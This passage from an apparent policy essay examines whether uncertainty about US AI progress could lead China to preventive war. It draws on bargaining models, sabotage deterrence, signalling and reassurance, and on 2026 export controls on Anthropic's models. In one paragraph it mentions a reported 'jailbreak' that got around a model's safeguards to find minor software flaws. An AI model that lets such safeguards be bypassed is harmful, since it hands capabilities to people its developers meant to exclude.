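Uncertainty can also discourage war when other states might join in, according to a study summarised in Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017). If one side is far stronger, no small ally can change the result, and the stronger side can attack with confidence. If the two sides are evenly matched, each additional country could decide the war, so the outcome is harder to predict and starting a war is riskier. In a war over Taiwan, Beijing would have to guess what the United States, Japan and others would do, and uncertainty about American AI would not make that guess easier.

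In *Learning When to Fight*, Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026) find that the effect of uncertain evidence on the incentive to fight depends on what the states are uncertain about. In their model, one state makes a final offer, and the other can first pay to learn its own strength, for example through secret exercises or weapons tests. Learning can bring peace. Suppose a state thinks a war is equally likely to be worth 20 or 60 to it, an average of 40. It would refuse an offer of 30, but would accept it after learning that the true value was 20.

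In this model, greater uncertainty can lead to more peace because it gives the state more reason to learn, but only if the uncertainty is already high and mostly concerns the state's own costs of war, such as how much hardship its public would accept. When states are unsure about their relative power, more uncertainty leads to more war. Uncertainty about AI is mostly about relative power, because software that made American forces stronger would make Chinese forces weaker by comparison.

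The risk of war in the model is highest when learning is moderately difficult. The state making the offer then cannot tell whether the other has learned its strength, and may make an offer that only a well-informed state would accept. If Beijing could find out how AI had changed the balance only through a long and difficult effort, Washington might face a similar problem in a crisis.

Gibilisco and colleagues also cite research on the spread of gunpowder artillery in the 15th century. Nobody knew at first how well cannons worked, and this uncertainty fuelled conflict. Conflict declined after battles showed what cannons could do. The case is a fairly close parallel to military AI, but it is only one technology, and rulers learned this by fighting wars.

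### Would faster progress make war less likely?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that if long uncertainty is dangerous, one remedy would be to get through it quickly. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when governments know something powerful may be coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply unsure of each other and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

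Kreps argues that rapid progress would be safer than slow progress if rivals could track it. She thinks test results, the size of training runs and the amount of computing power in use would be enough for governments to update their expectations, and she does not expect laboratories to publish everything. She also hopes that AGI could help leaders foresee how a crisis would develop, so that they misread each other less often.

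Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues that laboratories in a race cut corners on safety and security, and that the pace and complexity of change make international crises likely. He expects a state to feel strong pressure to strike first if it thinks a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

The illustration above suggests that speed alone would not help. Suppose that the truth becomes known after a time t, and that the window closes at a constant rate, staying open for an average time m. The chance that it is still open when the truth arrives is

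s = e^(−t/m)

This is more than one third when t is less than about 1.1 times m. If the window stays open for two years on average, waiting makes sense as long as Beijing will learn the truth within about two years and two months. If progress were twice as fast, Beijing might learn the truth in half the time, but the window would probably also close in half the time, and s would not change. Beijing would gain only if it learned faster *relative to* the change in the balance of power. Openness could achieve that whether progress was fast or slow, so most of the benefit that Kreps expects would come from openness rather than speed.

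Kreps also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. The rapid advances of 2026 make a shorter period of ambiguity more likely, but that would also give China less time to prepare.

### Beliefs, monopolies and the decision to attack

RAND researcher Karl Mueller, who thinks leaders' beliefs about AI matter more than its actual capabilities, argues in the same volume that a government must not only be afraid but also conclude that attacking would leave it better off than holding back. Hostility between states has been common but has rarely led to war, and Mueller sees no reason for deterrence to work less well in disputes over AI unless leaders come to believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous.

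Mueller's main counterexample is Japan in 1941, which went to war with the United States out of strategic desperation. A government may start a war without expecting an easy victory if it thinks peace will be worse. Mueller finds it plausible that Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in the race for AGI could feel the same way.

In the volume's final chapter, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more optimistic. They expect the major powers to reach AI milestones at nearly the same time, and think uncertainty about the size and duration of any lead would discourage dramatic attempts to exploit it. The leading country would hesitate to overturn the international order if its advantage might be gone in six months. This is a good argument for American caution, but it would reassure Beijing only if Chinese leaders thought Washington saw its own lead as uncertain.

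In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Burdette and Demelash examine three ways the race for AGI could lead to preventive war. They conclude that the probability is low in absolute terms. They also think a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

The value of waiting might explain that difference. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and might expect its new weapons to limit its losses in a war. A state that only fears a rival's AGI has just a forecast, and may hope to catch up. If this is right, the most dangerous moment would come after the uncertainty about AGI had ended. Beijing would then have to worry about an American attack on Chinese laboratories as well as its own decline, and fear of such an attack could give it a reason to strike first.

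Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is gloomier. His simplest model is a prisoner's dilemma. The United States and China would both do better by cooperating, which would bring the most economic growth, but each is better off sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. Possible "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes make matters worse. Cooperation becomes possible once Root includes dangers that threaten both countries, such as AI that its makers cannot control.

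The result depends on the assumption that sabotage leaves the attacker better off. If attacks on AI were expensive, easy to trace or ineffective, restraint could be the better policy even for a selfish government. Root's model is more useful for showing which assumptions lead to conflict than for estimating how likely it is.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. Their 2025 paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) explains that under MAIM, no state would make an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, because each would know that its rivals would respond with preventive sabotage.

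The proposal resembles the peaceful outcome in Debs and Monteiro's model, in which a credible threat keeps the rival from investing, so it also requires a good chance of detecting a forbidden project in time. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, doubts that this is possible. It argues that intelligence about the other side's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. AI improves gradually, and no single test result or training run marks the start of a bid for dominance.

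The essay also argues that the threat is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Supporters of sabotage could reply that a few well-chosen attacks, for example on software or power supplies, might cause enough delay. But delay is a much weaker threat than destruction, especially against an industry with many companies and sites.

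In Debs and Monteiro's model, lowering the cost of sabotage also leads to more mistaken attacks. If the cost of an attack falls from 0.2 to 0.05 and the other figures stay the same, the chance of detection must still reach two thirds to keep the peace, because that threshold does not depend on the cost of attacking. With a 50 percent chance of detection, attacks fall from 60 to 43 percent of confrontations, but the share that are mistakes rises from one in nine to five in nine. A state that can attack at low cost will do so on weaker evidence, so each side would have to expect sabotage even if it kept to the rules.

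Small attacks are also harder to deter, as Mueller notes, because an attacker may hope that nobody will trace them. China could not deny a large missile strike on American data centres, and such a strike could lead to nuclear war. Sabotage by hackers or agents could look like an accident. It could still start a larger war if the United States traced it to China, and so could a failure that the United States wrongly blamed on China.

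The United States can make sabotage less tempting by spreading its AI industry over more sites and keeping spare capacity. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller recommend prioritizing this resilience over winning the AI race or slowing it. Resilience does not threaten China, and it weakens a belief that a preventive attack requires, namely that acting now would stop the shift in power. But it costs money and reduces efficiency, which private companies may be unwilling to accept.

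### Following fast and other alternatives to war

Short of war, Beijing could strengthen its nuclear forces, and it could also withhold rare earths or take other limited steps to contain the United States. *Hedging for Better Bets*, a theoretical study of declining powers, finds that limited containment can also reveal a rising state's intentions. A rising state with hostile aims has less to gain by pretending to be friendly if the declining state is already taking precautions. Cooperation by a rising state therefore becomes more believable, and the declining state has less need for a preventive war.

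Beijing could also negotiate, but the United States may grow stronger during the talks. In another part of his dissertation, Dong models a declining state that cannot tell whether its rival is dragging out talks deliberately or has a genuine reason for delay. In the model, the rising state can hide deliberate stalling among ordinary delays and complete a peaceful shift in power before the talks end. If American models improved quickly while Chinese and American officials argued over the agenda for their AI talks, Beijing might suspect stalling even if the delays were innocent.

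Beijing's most promising alternative to striking first is to follow the US quickly. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, expecting China to put the technology to better use. It would then have good reason to spy on American laboratories but little reason to destroy them, since an attack would cut off the research it hoped to copy. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could effectively control an AGI built by a private company.

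Much of what China already does fits this strategy, including learning from American models and spreading AI through its economy. This does not prove that Beijing chose to be second, because companies short of chips would have to behave in much the same way.

Adding this option to the earlier illustration makes war much less attractive. Suppose that China loses 10 by following fast, but that doing so reduces its loss from a real shift from 100 to 50. With a 50 percent chance of a shift, its average loss is 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 35, compared with 40 from a war. If the shift turned out to be real, going to war would then reduce China's remaining loss only from 50 to 40.

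The advantage of following depends on how well it works. If following reduced the loss only to 80, the average loss would be 50, the same as from doing nothing and more than from a war that was certain to succeed. Following and such a war break even at a remaining loss of 60. American measures against distillation and the overseas rental of chips could therefore slow China down, as intended, but also weaken its best alternative to more drastic action.

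That is not enough to make war attractive. In the same illustration, a war with an 80 percent chance of stopping the shift would bring an average loss of 50, no better than following badly or doing nothing. To prefer war, Beijing would have to believe both that it could no longer keep up and that a war would very probably work. It can test whether it is keeping up by watching its own laboratories over the next year or two, but it could find out whether a war would work only by starting one.

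## What American secrecy, publicity and reassurance tell Beijing

Much of what Beijing sees of American AI comes from people with a reason to shape what others believe. Companies want customers and investors, officials want bargaining power, and armed forces want to frighten an enemy without showing it how to defend itself. Beijing has to allow for these motives before treating anything Americans say about AI as evidence of a power shift.

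### Discounting talk

An American AI company benefits from telling investors that the US lead is large and telling Congress that it is fragile, since fear of China strengthens the case for export controls. On 14 May 2026, while Trump was meeting Xi in Beijing, Anthropic warned in a report that Chinese laboratories could come within a few months of American ones through distillation, computers rented abroad and gaps in the controls.

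At the same summit, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was "substantially behind us" and that Washington could discuss AI with Beijing because "we are in the lead". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) treats this as an attempt to negotiate from strength, and contrasts it with Stanford's figure of a 2.7 percent gap. So some Chinese analysts already discount such claims, though they used a poor figure.

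Analysts can test a public claim of a US lead by asking what the speaker would lose if it were false. Bessent would have lost nothing, and he would probably have claimed a lead whether it was going to last three months or ten years. Suppose a Treasury secretary would claim a lead 98 percent of the time if it was lasting and 95 percent of the time if it was not. An analyst who had put the chance of a lasting lead at 20 percent should then raise it to 20.5 percent.

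Bessent also told CNBC to expect a "step-function jump" in the next models from Google and OpenAI, and said the government was consulting both companies about their release dates. His prediction deserves more weight because Beijing could check it within months and he would look foolish if nothing came. But "jump" is vague enough that he could apply it to a modest improvement.

Warnings of danger are harder to judge, because calling a product dangerous also advertises its power. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) cites a Financial Times count that found about five in every 1,000 words published by Anthropic and its chief executive in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and its chief executive. Critics said Anthropic's warnings helped bring about a US ban in June on foreign access to its best models. If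 the critics are right, the warnings lost the company business, and any it has issued since are harder to dismiss as advertising, though Anthropic could still be sincere and mistaken.

Observers can also find signals where there are none. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, was missing from the list of business leaders travelling to the May summit, then boarded Trump's plane during a refuelling stop in Alaska. Some took this as a subtle message to Beijing about chips. According to Nvidia sources cited in the Chinese press, Huang had arranged two days earlier to board there.

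### Why armed forces show some weapons and hide others

A state can't impress a rival with a weapon the rival doesn't know about, but revealing the weapon lets the rival start work on a defence. Green and Long study this trade-off in long peacetime rivalries in *Conceal or Reveal?* They find that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if the state could duplicate it, since losing one version would then matter less, and if the state doubts that its rival can find a countermeasure.

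A rough formula captures the logic. Let G be the political gain from revealing a capability and V its value in a war. Let q be the chance that the rival finds a countermeasure, and u the chance that the state has a substitute ready. Revealing the capability pays if

G > q(1 − u)V

The table applies this to AI, with invented figures that set G at 15 and V at 100.

| American capability | q | u | Expected loss from revealing it | Better choice |
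|---|---|---|---|---|
| A secret way into one Chinese command network | 0.9 | 0.1 | 81 | Conceal |
| A new method of tracking submarines | 0.5 | 0.2 | 40 | Conceal |
| Thousands of drones around Taiwan | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 | Reveal |
| A model that keeps finding new software flaws | 0.3 | 0.8 | 6 | Reveal |

On this logic, Washington would be willing to let Beijing know that its models are good at finding software flaws, but would hide the particular flaws it meant to use. Beijing can therefore infer almost nothing from American silence about submarine tracking. But when Washington would gain by showing a capability, such as a large working drone force, its silence is fair evidence that it does not have that capability yet.

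Washington's disclosures may also be misleading. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes how a state can reveal part of a capability to make rivals spend money defending against something they only partly understand.

Showing Beijing a weapon already in service deters an attack, because Beijing can see that it would lose a war now. But American officials who try to deter China by publicising future AI weapons may strengthen the case for preventive war. If a weapon is due in three years, its display suggests that China would do better to fight before it arrives.

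### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Governments usually give up more by acting than by talking, so their actions should be better evidence. The most striking action came on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

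The US order cutting off foreign users of Anthropic's models could alarm Beijing. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, feared that military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries would use the models. That suggests Washington thought they had serious military value and meant to deny it to China. The order also showed that Washington could cut off foreign users within a day, which would stop Chinese laboratories from distilling the models and might make an American lead last longer.

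There is also a much more ordinary explanation. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get round Fable's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The department often uses such private letters to restrict chip sales to particular buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. S&P Global (2026) reports that the official in charge of export controls told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed it. A government that had found a decisive weapon would probably have consulted its armed forces first, although alarm could also explain the haste.

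Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were not very frightened of the model and wanted to punish Anthropic for an earlier quarrel. Outsiders could not tell whether this was true because the government did not publish its reasons. Even American lawmakers were asking for the legal basis and the technical evaluations, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo, 2026).

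Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The reversal is at least as informative as the order. Before the order, for example, an analyst might have seen a 20 percent chance that Washington believed it had a decisive lead. If the order was three times as likely with that belief as without it, the analyst should have raised the estimate to 43 percent. But a government with that belief would have been much less likely to restore foreign access within three weeks. If it was a quarter as likely to do so as a government without the belief, the analyst should then have lowered the estimate to 16 percent, below where it stood before the order.

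Beijing still learned that Washington can cut off foreign access quickly, but doing so has a drawback. Gordon (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that the ban could push users towards open models, including Chinese ones that Washington cannot withdraw.

### Early access for the government

An executive order in June 2026 set up a "voluntary framework" under which developers share frontier models with the government for review. The order created no licensing system, but later that month OpenAI said it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations that the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration. In early August officials reportedly completed the framework but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump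 Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Early access means that Beijing may underestimate what American agencies can already use if it judges by public models. It also gives some support to the Chinese view that American companies are extensions of the state. The worst interpretation is that agencies use the weeks before a release to find flaws in foreign networks while the defenders still lack the model. A delayed release may also prolong the American lead by keeping a new model away from Chinese laboratories that might distil it. But Stratfor warns that the new restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell their own models.

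The innocent explanation for the delay is that the government uses it for defence. Just Security notes that the same order created a clearinghouse through which the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can find and fix software flaws. If Beijing saw many software makers issue security fixes shortly before each big release, it could infer that the government was probably using at least part of the delay for defence. Publishing the framework's general rules would give away few technical secrets and make the defensive explanation easier to believe.

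### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, after the company pressed for limits on the military use of Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions.

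Beijing can probably learn more about American intentions than about the size of the US lead from Washington's refusal to let suppliers limit its use of AI. Even so, the refusal is only weak evidence of a plan to use AI against China. Washington may want to keep aggressive options open, but most armed forces would object to a supplier having a say in their operations.

The quarrel should also make Beijing doubt that Washington controls American AI companies. Beijing should not take it as a sign that the Pentagon thinks frontier models are unimportant, because American forces reportedly used Claude in the war with Iran, which began at the end of that month. If the quarrel kept the armed forces from using one of the best American models, the United States would be slower to turn a technical lead into military power.

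### Public talk of stopping China

American analysts openly discuss attacks on Chinese AI. In August 2026 CNAS recommended that Washington run an exercise on how, and at what point, it might block a Chinese AGI project. It also recommended preparing to steal the technology if China got it first. Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and two co-authors proposed deterring AI projects with the threat of sabotage.

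A Chinese reader could conclude that well-connected Americans think AGI would shift power greatly, and that some would use force to keep a lead. But think tanks do not command forces, and an exercise can show that an attack is a bad idea. The CNAS recommendations also include diplomatic channels with China, and CNAS would lose little if the government ignored them. Target lists, budgets or rehearsals by the units that would carry out an attack would be far better evidence that Washington might attack.

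Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes nearly the opposite policy in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He suggests that both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that Washington make this its official doctrine. He accepts that promises alone would not remove the fear, because the two governments don't trust each other enough.

### When a promise of restraint is believable

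Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. In their model, the United States is either restrained, and would gain nothing from dominating its rival, or aggressive, and would gain V_D. The rival, here China, does not know which. The United States first chooses a signal and gives up m to send it. China then decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side would lose c. If China holds back, the United States acquires the advantage and decides whether to use it. If it does, China loses V_B, which is more than c.

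Suppose that c is 20, V_D is 50 and V_B is 100. One possible signal is a *sunk cost*, which the United States bears whatever it does later. A restrained United States would give up as much as 20 to avoid a war. An aggressive one would give up as much as 70, because peace would also let it gain 50 from dominance. An aggressive government would therefore make any such gesture that a restrained one would make, so China cannot use it to tell them apart. Spreading the cost over many years does not help, since the United States would still bear it however it behaved.

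*Tying hands* means accepting a penalty that applies only if the United States breaks its promise. With a penalty of 30, an aggressive United States would promise restraint, break its word and still gain 20. With a penalty of 50 or more, it would gain nothing by breaking its word, so both types would make the promise and keep it. China still would not know which type it faced, but it could rely on the promise either way.

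A tying-hands promise can reveal whether the United States is aggressive only in the special case where an aggressive United States would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused. It might fear, for example, that China would soon build powerful AI of its own. With these figures, the penalty would have to be at least 70, and the United States would have to lose at least 20 by leaving its advantage unused. An aggressive government would then refuse to promise, and China would attack, so reassurance would not prevent war.

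The main practical problem is finding a large enough penalty for breaking a promise to Beijing. American voters might not punish a president who did so, and a dominant country could ignore foreign opinion. Patell and Guest consider putting many American AI chips in a country that Washington does not control. American companies could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. But powerful AI might make the United States rich enough to afford the loss or strong enough to take the chips back. Patell and Guest call such schemes speculative and think Washington would be very unlikely to accept them today.

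### How much doubt Beijing could tolerate

Even a sincere government can change its mind or lose an election. Let p be the chance that a restrained United States becomes aggressive by the time it has the advantage. If China holds back, its average loss is pV_B, so it prefers peace only if

p ≤ c / V_B

The figures above give a limit of 20 percent. If each presidential election had a 10 percent chance of bringing a lasting turn towards aggression, the total chance would be 19 percent after two elections and 27 percent after three, so a promise would stop being good enough at the third election.

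This calculation assumes that the United States is certain to get a decisive advantage. If Beijing thinks the probability of that is a < 1, the limit on p rises to c / (aV_B).

| Chance that the United States gets a decisive advantage | Highest chance of aggression at which China holds back |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 25% | 80% |
| 20% or less | Any |

Doubt about whether a war would stop the United States also raises China's threshold for war. Patell and Guest therefore think modest measures could be enough while Beijing remains uncertain. Mazarr wrote in February 2026 that, according to most reports, Chinese experts did not expect a profound strategic disadvantage soon. If China's leaders agree, the United States needs to do little for now to keep China below the threshold, but a single dramatic breakthrough could change that.

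Patell and Guest's near-term suggestions include appointing officials with a record of restraint, giving Congress more say over first strikes, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave. Each measure is weak by itself, and the Pentagon's refusal to accept Anthropic's limits makes the last one less credible. New rules for secret AI weapons could even alarm Beijing, which might take them as a sign that such weapons were coming.

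For China, Taiwan is a bigger gap in the US promise of restraint. Patell and Guest define restraint as not threatening a rival's survival, so the United States could keep its promise and still use AI to defend the island. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons will protect China's survival anyway, the promise would address the less likely danger. Chinese leaders could believe it fully and still fear losing the chance to take Taiwan by force.

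### Does reassurance concede too much?

Patell and Guest argue that restraint is meant to benefit the United States, because even a war it won would probably do it severe harm. They are answering a possible objection that the United States should not make concessions to its adversaries, least of all by giving up its strongest options in advance. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a war against the Soviet Union.

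Their reply is partly convincing. A government with no wish to dominate China gives up little by promising not to, and an official who publicly insists on keeping that option gives Beijing some reason to think Washington might use it. But the benefit of such a promise depends on how likely a preventive war is. If the chance is very small, only measures that require little sacrifice are worth taking, and in this model promises of that kind are the least believable. Patell and Guest also worry that rivals could use fear of war to demand commitments on matters other than sovereignty, which Washington would have good reason to refuse.

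### The AI talks since May 2026

The two governments first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November their presidents agreed that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The talks lapsed after Trump returned to office, and he and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart them.

Bessent said that month that the talks would focus on keeping powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals. The Fudan researchers note that this moves attention away from US-China military competition. This focus makes agreement easier, but it does not address the fear that could lead to preventive war.

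When Trump and Xi met again in Washington in September, they agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides will use it to alert each other to serious incidents. Bessent also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said that month that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

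At their third meeting of the year, in Shenzhen in November, Xi called for cooperation on AI safety while Trump rejected global AI regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side could easily check whether the other was complying, and a military that kept humans involved could still gain a large advantage from AI. The same week, the United States tightened its rules on AI chips abroad, which CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counts among the tests of the improved relationship.

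Neither government would lose much by abandoning what the talks have produced so far. The alert channel may still prove valuable, because if an American data centre or a Chinese power grid failed during a crisis, a quick explanation could keep one side from mistaking an accident for sabotage. Shared testing methods could also help Beijing judge American models by a standard it trusts.

### What openness can correct

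Openness is most useful when Beijing fears an American capability that does not exist. If Chinese officials wrongly believed that a secret American model could run a war, test results might calm them. Long uncertainty about a rival's progress is dangerous, as Kreps argues, and secrecy prolongs it. But American companies have good reason to protect their methods from rivals.

Washington could reduce this conflict by revealing what a model can do without revealing how to build it. A score on a hard test helps a Chinese laboratory much less than the training method does. Some results would still be too sensitive to publish, such as those showing that a model can break into a particular kind of network. And if the results were alarming, publishing them would confirm Beijing's fears.

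Washington also cannot publish only the reassuring results without Beijing drawing conclusions from its silence at other times. Suppose Beijing thinks American laboratories' unreleased models are equally likely to be zero, three, six or nine months ahead of their public ones, an average of 4.5 months. If Washington disclosed the gap only when it was zero or three months, Beijing would take silence to mean six or nine, an average of 7.5. An administration with a six-month gap would then do better to disclose it too, and Beijing would take any remaining silence to mean nine.

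A fixed reporting schedule, agreed before anyone knows the results, would avoid some of this. If laboratories reported the abilities of their unreleased models every quarter, a report would not in itself suggest that something had happened. Missing a report would still raise suspicion, however, so Washington would have to keep publishing even when it would rather hide a large lead.
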